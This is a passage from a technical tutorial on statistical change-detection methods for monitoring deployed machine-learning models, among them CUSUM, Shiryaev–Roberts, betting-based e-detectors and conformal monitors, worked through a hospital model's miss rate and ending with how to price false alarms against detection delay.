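The CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, cannot build up such a reserve of good luck. Write $f_0$ for the baseline distribution of an observation and $f_1$ for its distribution after the change. The running total is

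$$W_t = \max\left\{0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)}\right\}, \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

and the alarm comes when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. The logarithm is a score for the latest observation. It is positive if the observation is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if it is less likely.

The hospital can update its CUSUM after every case, without waiting for the end of the day. A miss has probability 0.20 under the baseline and 0.30 after the change, so it adds $\ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405$ to the total. A hit has probability 0.80 before and 0.70 after, so it changes the total by $\ln(0.70/0.80) = -0.134$. While the true positive rate is 80%, the average score is about −0.026 and the total keeps returning to zero. Once the rate falls to 70%, the average score is +0.028 and the total climbs.

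Resetting the total at zero has the same effect as searching for the most likely change point. For each past case, the hospital could add up the scores from that case to the present, as if the change had begun there. The CUSUM equals the largest of these sums (or zero, if they are all negative), so the hospital can keep one running total instead of computing every sum.

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, show how much the reset matters. They compared a CUSUM with a display popular among surgeons, which adds up expected minus observed deaths and never resets. In one simulation, patients had a 10% risk of death and six in a row died just before the hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was over its limit in every run and the display in only 32% of runs. The CUSUM was certain to pass its limit of 3.4 because six deaths add 3.6 to its total, whatever had happened before.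 In another comparison, the death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1% from the first patient. The display was then more likely than the CUSUM to be over its limit at patients 25 and 50, but the CUSUM was more likely to be over its limit from patient 75.

According to SAS, CUSUMs are more efficient than Shewhart charts for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. In the hospital, a fall of 5 points is 1.25 standard deviations of the daily rate, and a fall of 10 points is 2.5. In the master's thesis *Towards Fair ML*, Kruyt (2023) compared Shewhart charts, an EWMA, a CUSUM and two sequential tests for fairness monitoring, using 13 synthetic datasets with different kinds of bias. The CUSUM and the two sequential tests were the most effective, but synthetic data from one thesis is not enough to show which chart is best for real models.

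### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

The CUSUM keeps only the most likely change point. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible change point, using likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

In the hospital, $R_t$ is $1 + R_{t-1}$ multiplied by 1.5 after a miss or by 0.875 after a hit. The alarm sounds when $R_t$ reaches a threshold $A$.

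The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is best at detecting changes that come after a long quiet period. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, with every method set to an ARL of 1,000, the CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for many later change points. *Beyond boundaries* cites a numerical comparison with the same pattern. It also cites a 2009 proof that Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal for detecting a distant change if the operator restarts the procedure after each false alarm.

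The CUSUM is the better choice for a newly released model, which is most at risk in its first days, when a configuration error or an unfamiliar population may show up. Shiryaev–Roberts is a reasonable alternative for a model that has run for a year. Choosing between them usually matters less than choosing the right size of change to look for.

### Why delay is about ln(ARL) divided by information

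A short calculation with the hospital's numbers gives a general rule for how quickly a monitor can detect a change.

Start with false alarms. While the true positive rate is 80%, the likelihood ratio of the next case is 1.5 with probability 0.2 and 0.875 with probability 0.8. Its average is

$$0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.875 = 1,$$

and the average is 1 for any pair of distributions under which the same outcomes are possible. The expected value of $R_t$ therefore grows by exactly one with each case. It follows that, at the moment of a false alarm, the expected value of the statistic equals the expected number of cases so far, which is the ARL. Since the statistic is at least $A$ at that moment, the ARL is at least $A$.

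The same bound works for the CUSUM. When its total reaches $b$, the likelihood ratio for the most likely change point is $e^b$. That ratio is one of the terms that make up $R_t$, and all the terms are positive, so $R_t$ is at least $e^b$ too. A CUSUM with threshold $b$ therefore never raises an alarm before a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with threshold $e^b$, and its ARL is at least $e^b$. To guarantee an ARL of 73,000 cases, the hospital can set

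$$b = \ln 73{,}000 \approx 11.2.$$

Now suppose the change happens. The average score per case becomes

$$I = \sum_x f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = 0.30 \times 0.405 - 0.70 \times 0.134 \approx 0.0282.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed distribution from the baseline, and it measures how much information each case carries about the change. A total that starts at zero and gains 0.0282 per case needs about 398 cases to reach 11.2, or 4 days. In general,

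$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{I}.$$

The CUSUM is slowest to detect a change when its statistic is at zero as the change occurs. Because the statistic can be at zero whenever the change occurs, Lorden's worst-case delay is the same for every change point, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes.

No other monitor can beat the CUSUM by much when the ARL is large. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that the ratio between the CUSUM's worst-case delay and the smallest possible one approaches 1 as the required ARL grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal. If its threshold is set to give exactly the required ARL, no procedure with an equal or longer ARL has a shorter worst-case delay. Pollak's criterion has the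 same first-order limit on delay. *Beyond boundaries* reports that a version of Shiryaev–Roberts with a random starting value comes extremely close to the optimum on that criterion.

Raising the ARL tenfold, to one false alarm every 20 years, increases the hospital's detection delay by only $\ln 10 / 0.0282 \approx 82$ cases, or less than a day.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the hospital wants to catch a fall to 75%, half the size of the previous one, and recalculates its scores for that change, the information per case drops to 0.0074 and the delay nearly quadruples to about 1,517 cases, or 15 days.

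### How far to trust the first-order figures

By this rule, the CUSUM takes 4 days to detect a fall to 70%, while the Shewhart chart took 3.5 days with a similar ARL, even though the CUSUM is supposed to be optimal. The discrepancy arises because the 398 and 1,517 cases are first-order figures, which ignore terms that become unimportant only when the ARL is very large. *First-order optimal sequential subspace change-point detection* (2018) describes one of these terms, a constant in the ARL formula, as unimportant for the asymptotic analysis, but it is important for the hospital.

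A more exact calculation shows that a CUSUM with threshold 11.2 would have an ARL of about 3.5 million cases, or nearly a century, when the hospital asked for only two years, or 73,000 cases. Lowering the threshold to about 7.3 gives the ARL it asked for and cuts the delay in detecting a fall to 70% to about 230 cases, or 2.3 days. For a fall to 75%, the delay is about 7 days, compared with 22 for the Shewhart chart.

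The bound is loose because neighbouring change points fit the data almost equally well. When the CUSUM reaches its threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic contains dozens of terms nearly as large as the largest one, so it passed the equivalent threshold long before. The bound is much tighter for Shiryaev–Roberts. With $A = 73{,}000$, its ARL would be about 85,000 cases and its delay about 260. An operator who cannot calculate or simulate the ARL may therefore do better with Shiryaev–Roberts than with a CUSUM whose threshold comes from the logarithm.

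The first-order rule is still useful for planning. A minute's calculation shows whether a monitor could detect a given change in days or in months, and how the detection time depends on the size of the change.

### The cost of looking for the wrong change

The hospital's scores are designed for a fall to 70%. If the true rate falls to 75%, a miss still adds 0.405 and a hit still subtracts 0.134, but the average gain is only 0.0012 per case. The total then reaches 11.2 mostly through chance, after roughly 2,000 cases, compared with about 1,500 for scores designed for 75%. If the rate falls only to 76%, the average score is negative, and the total keeps returning to zero, as it does when the rate hasn't fallen.

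Designing for too small a fall adds less delay. If the rate falls to 60%, scores designed for 70% take about 136 cases to reach a total of 11.2, compared with 107 for scores designed for 60%. The hospital should therefore design the CUSUM for the smallest fall it would act on and accept a slightly slower alarm for larger ones.

A small change is hard to detect even with a CUSUM designed for its exact size. Steiner and Woodall simulated a death rate that rose from 10% to 12.5% at the hundredth patient, using an ARL of about 1,300 patients. A hundred patients after the change, a CUSUM designed for a doubling of the odds of death was over its limit in 12% of simulations. One designed for the actual increase would have been over its limit in only 15%.

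A CUSUM also detects changes in only one direction. To detect improvements, the hospital can run a second CUSUM with scores for a rise in the true positive rate. An alarm from that chart is useful because it means the baseline is out of date. If the model now flags 85% of patients who need care and the chart that detects decreases still assumes 80%, it will not detect a drop back to 80%.

### Adjusting for each patient's risk

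Covariate shift can also set off a CUSUM. Suppose the hospital's model misses 10% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and a new clinic raises the share of hard cases from a third to two-thirds. The true positive rate falls from 80% to 70%, and the CUSUM raises an alarm within days, although the model is no worse at detecting either kind of case.

Surgeons have the same problem, because those who take the most dangerous operations lose more patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved it by letting the scores depend on each patient's risk before the operation. Let $p_t$ be the expected probability that patient $t$ dies, and let $\rho$ be the factor by which the odds of death must rise to count as a change. The score is

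$$\log\frac{\rho}{1 - p_t + \rho p_t}\ \text{ if the patient dies}, \qquad \log\frac{1}{1 - p_t + \rho p_t}\ \text{ if the patient survives}.$$

These are ordinary CUSUM scores, except that both distributions now vary from patient to patient. An unexpected death adds more to the sum than an expected one. With $\rho = 2$, the death of a patient in the lowest risk category, who has a 2.5% chance of dying, adds 0.67, and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient whose chance of dying is slightly over 50%, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

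Steiner and colleagues applied the method to 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. They used the first two years to estimate how a standard risk score predicted death within 30 days, and found expected death rates ranging from 2.5% to 86%. They then compared adjusted and unadjusted charts for the following years.

The unadjusted charts were misleading for both groups of operations. The trainee surgeons' chart signalled an improvement around March 1995, and one experienced surgeon's chart signalled a rise in deaths just before the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment. The trainees had been given easier patients, and if one of their operations ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case was recorded as that surgeon's.

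The study also shows the benefit of exact thresholds and well-chosen scores. Steiner and colleagues calculated the ARL numerically by dividing the range of the CUSUM into about 250 steps and tracking the probability of moving between them. A limit of 4.5 gave an ARL of about 9,600 patients, or nine years. For the same ARL, the logarithm rule would have given a limit of 9.2. When the odds of death doubled, their chart took 215 patients on average to raise an alarm, compared with 485 for a chart with the same ARL that added up observed minus expected deaths.

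The hospital can use the same formula for its model by replacing death with a miss. A rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds of a miss by 1.71, so $\rho = 1.71$. A miss then adds 0.47 for an easy case and 0.29 for a hard one, while a hit subtracts 0.07 and 0.25, respectively. As long as the model keeps missing 10% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, the average score is negative for both kinds, so the new clinic cannot push the total steadily upwards.

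However, a risk-adjusted chart tests only whether the model does worse than expected on the patients it receives, not whether more patients go without care because hard cases have become more common. The adjustment can also hide unfairness. If patients in group $b$ are harder to flag because the training data contained few people like them, and the risk model predicts more misses in group $b$ as a result, the adjusted chart will not show that gap. For fairness monitoring, it makes sense to adjust only for features that the hospital would accept as reasons for a higher miss rate, and to keep an unadjusted chart beside the adjusted one.

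No risk model includes every risk factor. The surgeons' score, for example, left out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries. Steiner and colleagues explain that both depend on the surgeon's own judgement, so a surgeon could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, and always appear to do better than predicted.

### What the optimality results assume

The proofs by Lorden and Moustakides assume that the operator knows the baseline distribution. In practice the hospital estimates its 80% from past cases, and an error in that estimate can make false alarms much more frequent than planned.

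The proofs also assume that observations are independent. Suppose a software fault records every patient twice. Each miss then adds 0.81 instead of 0.405, which has the same effect as halving the threshold. The guaranteed ARL falls from 73,000 patients to its square root, about 270. Repeat visits by the same patient, or a faulty scanner that spoils a morning's images, cause a milder version of this problem. A CUSUM can still be used on dependent observations if the likelihood ratio accounts for the dependence. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the delay rule still holds if the average log-likelihood ratio per observation converges to a constant. But the operator then needs a model of how each observation depends on earlier ones.

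Finally, the operator has to specify the distribution after the change. Lorden's paper relaxes this requirement for a broad class of standard distributions, including the one for the hits and misses in the hospital. His rule searches over both the size and starting point of the change, and to first order it is as fast as a CUSUM designed for the true size. Shin and colleagues point out that the search needs more and more memory and computing time as the stream gets longer. Operators often limit the search to a recent window, but the best window length depends on the unknown size of the change.

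Hits and misses are unusually convenient because a single probability describes their whole distribution. For loan amounts or safety scores, the operator may not know the form of the distribution before or after the change, and both are needed to compute the likelihood ratios that the chart adds up.

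## Monitors that need few assumptions about the data

Suppose the hospital replaces hits and misses with a harm score. A reviewer grades each case from 0, if the model's decision did no harm, to 1, if it contributed to a death. When nothing is wrong, the average score is at most 0.2. The scores vary with the season, the mix of patients and the reviewer, so the hospital cannot specify their distribution or compute the likelihood ratios that a CUSUM needs. It can still monitor the average by betting, the method that Chugg and colleagues used to compare two groups.

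### Betting against a baseline mean

A bettor starts with 1 and stakes part of her money on the average being too high. Let $X_t$ be the latest score, $m$ the highest acceptable mean and $\lambda$ a stake between 0 and 1. Each case multiplies her wealth by

$$L_t = 1 + \lambda\left(\frac{X_t}{m} - 1\right).$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1/8$, a score of 0 multiplies her wealth by 0.875, a score of 0.2 leaves it unchanged and a score of 1 multiplies it by 1.5. The factors 0.875 and 1.5 are also the likelihood ratios for a hit and a miss in the hospital's CUSUM. Unlike the likelihood ratios, the bet also works for all scores between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution.

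Shin and colleagues use this bet for any metric with known upper and lower limits. The only other requirement is that, before any change, the expected value of the next score given the past is at most $m$. The average of $L_t$ is then at most 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain, however she decides when to stop, and her wealth is therefore an e-process.

Ville's inequality, which set the alarm threshold in the fairness test, follows from this. Suppose she stops as soon as her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If she has probability $p$ of ever reaching it, her expected wealth when she stops is at least $p/\alpha$. That expectation cannot exceed 1, so $p$ is at most $\alpha$.

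The best stake depends on how much the mean will rise and how variable the scores will be, and the hospital knows neither in advance. Shin and colleagues split the initial money among many stakes and add up the results. This keeps the guarantee, because an average of valid bets is also valid. Reporting only the stake that has done best so far would generally break the guarantee.

### Restarting the bet

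A bettor who starts on the first day, as in the fairness test, is slow to detect late changes. While the hospital's true positive rate stays at 80%, the logarithm of her wealth falls by about 0.026 per case. After two years without a change, or 73,000 cases, it has fallen by almost 1,900. If the rate then drops to 70%, she needs about 67,000 cases, or nearly two more years, to win back her losses.

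Shin and colleagues solve this problem by giving the bettor a new dollar before every case. She bets each dollar separately from then on, so there is always a bet that started close to the change. The monitor can track her total wealth or the wealth from her most successful dollar:

$$M_t^{\text{sum}} = L_t\,(M_{t-1}^{\text{sum}} + 1), \qquad M_t^{\max} = L_t\,\max\{M_{t-1}^{\max}, 1\},$$

both starting from zero. The first has the form of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and the second that of the CUSUM, with bets in place of likelihood ratios. Both are e-detectors. While nothing has changed, the bettor cannot expect to have more than the number of dollars she has received, so at any stopping time $\tau$

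$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau].$$

As with Shiryaev–Roberts, this bounds the ARL. If $T$ is the first time that $M_t$ reaches a threshold $b$, then $M_T$ is at least $b$ and

$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T] \ge \mathbb{E}_\infty[M_T] \ge b.$$

The bound holds for harm scores as well as for hits and misses, so the hospital can set the threshold at 73,000 without simulating anything.

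An e-detector also limits early false alarms, which an ARL alone does not. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give the bound

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(T \le n) \le \frac{n}{b}.$$

If the bettor stops at the alarm or at case $n$, whichever comes first, she has received at most $n$ dollars, so her expected wealth is at most $n$. An alarm requires a wealth of $b$, so the chance of a false alarm by case $n$ is at most $n/b$. For the hospital, that chance is at most 4.1% in the first month of 3,000 cases.

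As with the classical charts, the sum never raises an alarm later than the maximum at the same threshold. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum unless the operator knows the baseline well enough to calculate a lower threshold for the maximum.

Shin and colleagues illustrate the difference between the sum and the maximum with the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. The baseline was an average margin of −1 or worse, and the monitors were set to detect an average above +1. The margins varied too much from season to season for a simple model, so the researchers assumed only that no game ends with a margin above 80 points. They set the ARL to at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. LeBron James rejoined the team in 2014, and its results improved sharply. The sum raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, during his first season back, and the maximum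 on 6 February 2016.

If cases after the change are independent and follow one distribution, there is also a bound on the delay, which does not depend on the ARL being large. Let $I$ and $V$ be the mean and variance of $\log L_t$ after the change. The worst-case delay is at most

$$\frac{\ln b}{I} + \frac{V}{I^2} + 1.$$

For hits and misses and a fall to 70%, this is 475 cases. The actual figure is about 260 cases, which is the delay of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with the same threshold.

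### What a limit on the PFA costs

The hospital can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm by giving the bettor less money. Instead of a dollar per case, she receives $w_s$ before case $s$, and these amounts add up to at most 1. Her expected wealth then never exceeds 1, and by Ville's inequality an alarm raised when her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ has a PFA of at most $\alpha$.

The price is a longer delay for late changes. A bet that starts at case $s$ has only $w_s$ to work with, so it has to grow by a factor of $1/(\alpha w_s)$ to cause an alarm by itself. Take $w_s = 1/(s(s+1))$, which adds up to exactly 1, and a PFA of 5%. By the same first-order rule as before, the delay in detecting a fall to 70% is:

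| Time of the change | ARL of 73,000 cases | PFA of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | 398 cases | 675 cases |
| After two years | 398 cases | 901 cases |
| After ten years | 398 cases | 1,016 cases |

Saha and Ramdas use weights that shrink more slowly, roughly as $1/(s \ln^2 s)$, but the extra delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The worst-case delay over all change points is therefore infinite.

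A limit on the PFA makes sense when an alarm automatically takes a model out of service, or when a false accusation would have serious consequences. If an alarm only means that an engineer spends an hour checking logs, one false alarm every two years is worth accepting to find faults in less than half the time.

### Comparing live errors with test errors

The bets so far need a value for $m$. A regulator or a contract may supply one, but often the only guide is how the model performed on held-out data before release. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether the model's risk has risen above its original level by more than a tolerance:

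$$R_{\text{live}} > R_{\text{source}} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $R_{\text{source}}$ is the average loss on the kind of data used to build the model, and $R_{\text{live}}$ is the average loss in use. Neither is known exactly, so the monitor computes an upper confidence bound for the source risk once, from the held-out data, and updates a lower confidence bound for the live risk as outcomes arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus $\varepsilon$. The live bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the PFA is at most 5%.

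A small held-out sample makes this monitor much less sensitive. Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 held-out patients and the tolerance is 5 points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, adds 4.3 points for the uncertainty in the 10%. The monitor raises an alarm only when its lower confidence bound on the live error rate is above 19.3%. With 10,000 held-out patients, this threshold is 16.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses can be much tighter.

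This test's advantage is that it ignores harmless shifts. In one of the paper's examples, the share of positive cases falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes remain easy to tell apart, so the model still works. It also places no restriction on how the data shift. But the loss must have an upper limit, which rules out the logarithmic loss that many classifiers minimise in training.

When the live risk drifts, the test compares the source risk with the average live risk since launch, so it is slow to detect late changes. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of them rejects. As Shin and colleagues recount, Lorden proved that this gives an ARL of at least $1/\alpha$ if the observations are independent and identically distributed and every test uses the same rule at level $\alpha$. *Sequential change detection via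 backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-detection problem, and its method has a shorter expected delay when the shift raises the loss more.

### Comparing the stream with its own past

A monitor can also work without a baseline, by checking whether new observations look like earlier ones. Conformal test martingales do this with ranks. The monitor gives each observation a "strangeness" score, such as the size of the prediction error, and computes

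$$p_t = \text{the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one},$$

with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution, every rank is equally likely and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is.

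The monitor then bets against uniformity. To detect growing errors, it can multiply its wealth by $1.5 - p_t$, which averages 1 when $p_t$ is uniform. An error in the top 5% multiplies the wealth by at least 1.45. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps the PFA at or below $\alpha$, again by Ville's inequality.

Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise these monitors for responding to any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. Evidence of a change also weakens over time, because observations from after the change join the set used for comparison. Once a model has produced large errors for long enough, another large error no longer looks unusual.

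The older conformal detectors are also much slower than necessary. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) show in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay of these detectors can grow in proportion to the time before the change under a limit on the PFA, and with the square root of the ARL under an ARL requirement. Their September 2026 method restarts the bet at every observation, much like the bettor with a new dollar for each case, and also restarts the mixture of betting strategies, so its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change or of the ARL. Raising the ARL from 10,000 to a million multiplies its square root by 10 but its logarithm by only 1.5.

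In one simulation, the mean of a normal distribution rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and both methods had a PFA limit of 5%. For the latest change tested, the restarted method's median delay was about 350 times shorter. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that, for late changes and independent observations, no detector can do better to first order. Early changes are harder for any such method to detect because there is little earlier data for comparison.

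When the baseline is unknown, Saha and Ramdas run an e-detector against every possible baseline and track the smallest value, so an alarm means that no single baseline fits the whole stream. For a bounded metric, this detects a change in the mean in either direction. But if such a monitor limits the PFA, it may never detect a given change. The limit requires a high probability that the monitor never raises an alarm on a stream that follows the new distribution from the start, so there is some chance that it will never raise one after a change to that distribution either.

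### Allowing for a harmless change in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces unnecessary alarms by adjusting a conformal monitor for mild covariate shift. The paper illustrates this with a simulated model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the model should still work, because the training data included many of them and their risk is low and easy to predict. Its predictions could become unreliable if the patient population became much older or if a new infection caused severe illness in children.

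WATCH runs two monitors. One tracks only the inputs and never raises an alarm. When it detects a shift, the main monitor gives more weight to past patients who resemble the current ones. In the simulations, this prevented an alarm when the patients became younger. When they became much older, the past data had too few similar patients for the adjustment to work, and the main monitor raised an alarm. It also raised an alarm for the new infection. Because the input monitor had detected no shift, this alarm pointed to a change in the relation between age and sepsis.

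The weights depend on an estimate of how the input distribution has changed, and the guarantee holds only if that estimate is right. Earlier versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory needs. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the theory and report that the correction does not affect the experiments.

### Monitoring calibration

Some failures barely affect the error rate. A model that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital might keep the same average error but become overconfident, so that far more stays fall outside its predicted range. Farran designed PITMonitor to detect such changes. For each patient, it records the probability that the model gave to a stay no longer than the actual one, called the probability integral transform (PIT). The PITs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the model is well calibrated, but cluster near 0 and 1 if it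 becomes overconfident.

PITMonitor does not require the model to be well calibrated at the start. It ranks each PIT among the earlier ones, as a conformal monitor does, and bets that the ranks will fall where they have fallen most often in the past. It therefore detects changes in calibration, so a model that has always been overconfident causes no alarm, but one whose calibration improves can.

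Farran tested PITMonitor on the 10,000 simulated streams used to compare the library's drift detectors, with a change after 2,500 observations. The table shows PITMonitor and the three detectors that raised a false alarm in fewer than 10% of streams. Each of the last three columns gives the share of streams in which the detector found the change and its mean delay in observations.

| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Local change that spreads |
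|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |

PITMonitor found the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN did too, faster and with fewer false alarms. PITMonitor's advantage over ADWIN is a guarantee that the probability of a false alarm stays at or below 5%, however long the stream runs.

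That limit makes late changes harder to detect. PITMonitor uses the weights $1/(s(s+1))$, so a bet that starts at observation 2,500 has to grow by a factor of about 125 million to cause an alarm by itself. Farran warns that after a much longer period without a change, the evidence may fade before the wealth reaches the threshold. Using fewer bins to record past ranks, or clearing the record periodically, may help.

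### Hundreds of alarms on clean data

All these guarantees depend on an assumption about how observations are related. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) show how badly a monitor can perform when that assumption is false. They studied three forecasting models on five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. Each model predicted the next 96 steps, and a small adapter kept correcting its forecasts as the true values came in. A conformal monitor used the adapter's errors to determine when the adapter needed protection.

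The monitor raised at least one false alarm in each of 135 runs on clean data. Han and colleagues then fed the same p-values to e-detectors with a threshold of 10,000. If the guarantee had held, one might have expected one to five false alarms in a run of this length. The sum version raised at least 193 in every run, with a median of 320 and a maximum of 1,464. In a larger set of clean runs, e-detectors raised an alarm in all 405, even with a threshold of 100,000.

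Much of the problem comes from overlapping forecasts. Each forecast covers 96 future values and shares 95 of them with the next forecast, so a single odd value raises 96 scores in a row, making the scores far from exchangeable. Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation with nothing to detect and a PFA limit of 5%, which allows about 3 false alarms in 60 runs. There were 2 or 3 false alarms when each forecast used fresh data and 58 or 59 when the data overlapped.

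The unadapted models' errors also caused a false alarm in all 45 runs, so adaptation was not the only cause. But adaptation made real changes harder to detect. Within 960 steps of a lasting change, an e-detector applied to the unadapted models' errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs. One applied to the adapter's errors raised none, because the adapter had already adjusted to the change.

Other monitors did not solve the problem. When Han and colleagues tested WATCH on 180 clean runs, it raised a false alarm in all of them, and in 141 the alarm came before its adjustment for the inputs had begun. They had to choose which input features to give it, so another configuration might do better. A CUSUM with a threshold adjusted for dependence raised a false alarm in 144 of the 180 runs, including every run on four of the five streams and none on the fifth.

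Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. This cut the share of replays with a false alarm from about 65% to about 4%, but it discards almost 99% of the scores and still has no guarantee on real data.

The bet on a bounded mean does not need exchangeability, but dependence can also invalidate it. The bet requires the expected next score to be at most $m$ given everything that came before, and a long-run average below $m$ does not ensure this. When the software fault records every patient twice, a miss multiplies the bettor's wealth by $1.5^2 = 2.25$ and a hit multiplies it by $0.875^2 \approx 0.77$. With the miss rate still at 20%, her expected wealth grows by about 6% per patient, so a starting stake of one dollar has an expected value of more than 400 dollars after 100 patients.

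An operator can check for such problems by running the monitor on past data from a long period when the model is known to have worked well. If a monitor with an ARL of 10,000 raises dozens of alarms in 50,000 clean observations, its assumptions are wrong for that stream.

### Where classical charts still do better

An operator who knows the baseline distribution can use an exact threshold, but for the hospital's hits and misses, a CUSUM with such a threshold is only about 30 cases faster than the sum e-detector. Shin and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the rate of a yes-or-no outcome rose from 50% to 60%, with an ARL of 500. A CUSUM designed for exactly this change had the shortest worst-case delay, 91 observations. Their e-detector used only the assumption that the new rate would be between 51% and 99%, yet it was often faster than the CUSUM when the change came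 late. A classical chart that also estimated the new rate had the longest worst-case delay, 124 observations, even with an exact threshold.

The difference can be much larger when the metric is usually very stable. Suppose the hospital's harm scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.01, and the mean rises to 0.22. By the first-order rule with an ARL of 73,000, a CUSUM that uses this knowledge needs about 6 cases to detect the rise. The bettor needs about 119, even with the largest stake the rules allow, because her guarantee must cover every distribution on the range from 0 to 1 with a mean of at most 0.2, including ones in which a score of 0.22 is unremarkable. If the hospital knows that scores before any change always lie between 0.15 and 0.25, she can bet on their position within that range, and the delay falls to about 34 cases.

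A classical chart can also detect changes that do not affect the mean. If half the patients begin to receive much better care and the other half much worse, the average harm score may stay at 0.2. The bet on the mean will then miss the change, but a chart designed to detect a wider spread of scores can find it.

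## Setting the alarm threshold

So far the hospital has accepted one false alarm every two years without checking whether that is a good target. Allowing fewer false alarms makes detection slower, so the right target depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a delay in detection.

### Pricing a false alarm and a day of delay

The hospital first decides which change is harmful enough to act on, and it has already chosen a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 70%. Next it estimates the costs of false alarms and late detection. The figures here are invented. Suppose investigating a false alarm takes \$5,000 of staff time. After a fall to 70%, the model misses ten more of every 100 patients who need care. If each extra miss does \$20,000 of harm, late detection costs an average of \$2,000 per patient who needs care, or \$200,000 a day with 100 such patients a day. The hospital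 also needs a guess at how often the model fails in this way, say once in every 73,000 such patients, or once every two years.

Let $\gamma$ be the ARL, $c$ the cost of a false alarm, $r$ the rate of changes per case, $h$ the harm per case of delay and $I$ the information per case. With the rule that delay is about $\ln(\text{ARL})/I$, the average cost per case is

$$C(\gamma) = \frac{c}{\gamma} + r\,h\,\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}.$$

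A longer ARL reduces the first term and increases the second. The derivative, $-c/\gamma^2 + rh/(I\gamma)$, is zero when

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c\,I}{r\,h} = \frac{5{,}000 \times 0.02817}{2{,}000/73{,}000} \approx 5{,}140.$$

The ARL with the lowest cost is therefore about 5,140 cases, or one false alarm every 51 days. The table compares it with alternatives, using more exact delays than the first-order rule gives.

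| ARL in cases | One false alarm every | Detection delay | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 days | 87 cases | \$182,500 | \$87,000 | \$269,500 |
| 5,140 | 51 days | 140 cases | \$35,500 | \$140,000 | \$175,500 |
| 36,500 | year | 208 cases | \$5,000 | \$208,000 | \$213,000 |
| 73,000 | two years | 230 cases | \$2,500 | \$230,000 | \$232,500 |

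The hospital's original target costs about a third more than the best one. The first-order rule overstates every delay in the table by roughly 160 cases, but this hardly affects which ARL is cheapest because the error is nearly the same in each row. Label delay and repair time add the same amount at every threshold, so they do not affect the choice.

The prices only have to be roughly right, because an ARL of twice the best value raises the total cost by about 3%, and half the best value by about 7%. An ARL ten times too long raises the cost by about 25%, while one ten times too short more than doubles it, so a hospital unsure of its prices should choose the longer ARL.

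Detecting smaller changes means accepting more frequent false alarms. If the hospital wants to detect a fall to 75%, the harm per case halves, but the information per case drops to about a quarter. The formula then gives an ARL of about 2,700 cases.

At 5,140 cases, the hospital investigates about 14 false alarms for every real failure. This is the cheapest setting only if staff take every alarm equally seriously. If they start ignoring alarms, a real failure could go unnoticed for months, and the \$5,000 cost assigned to each false alarm was too low.

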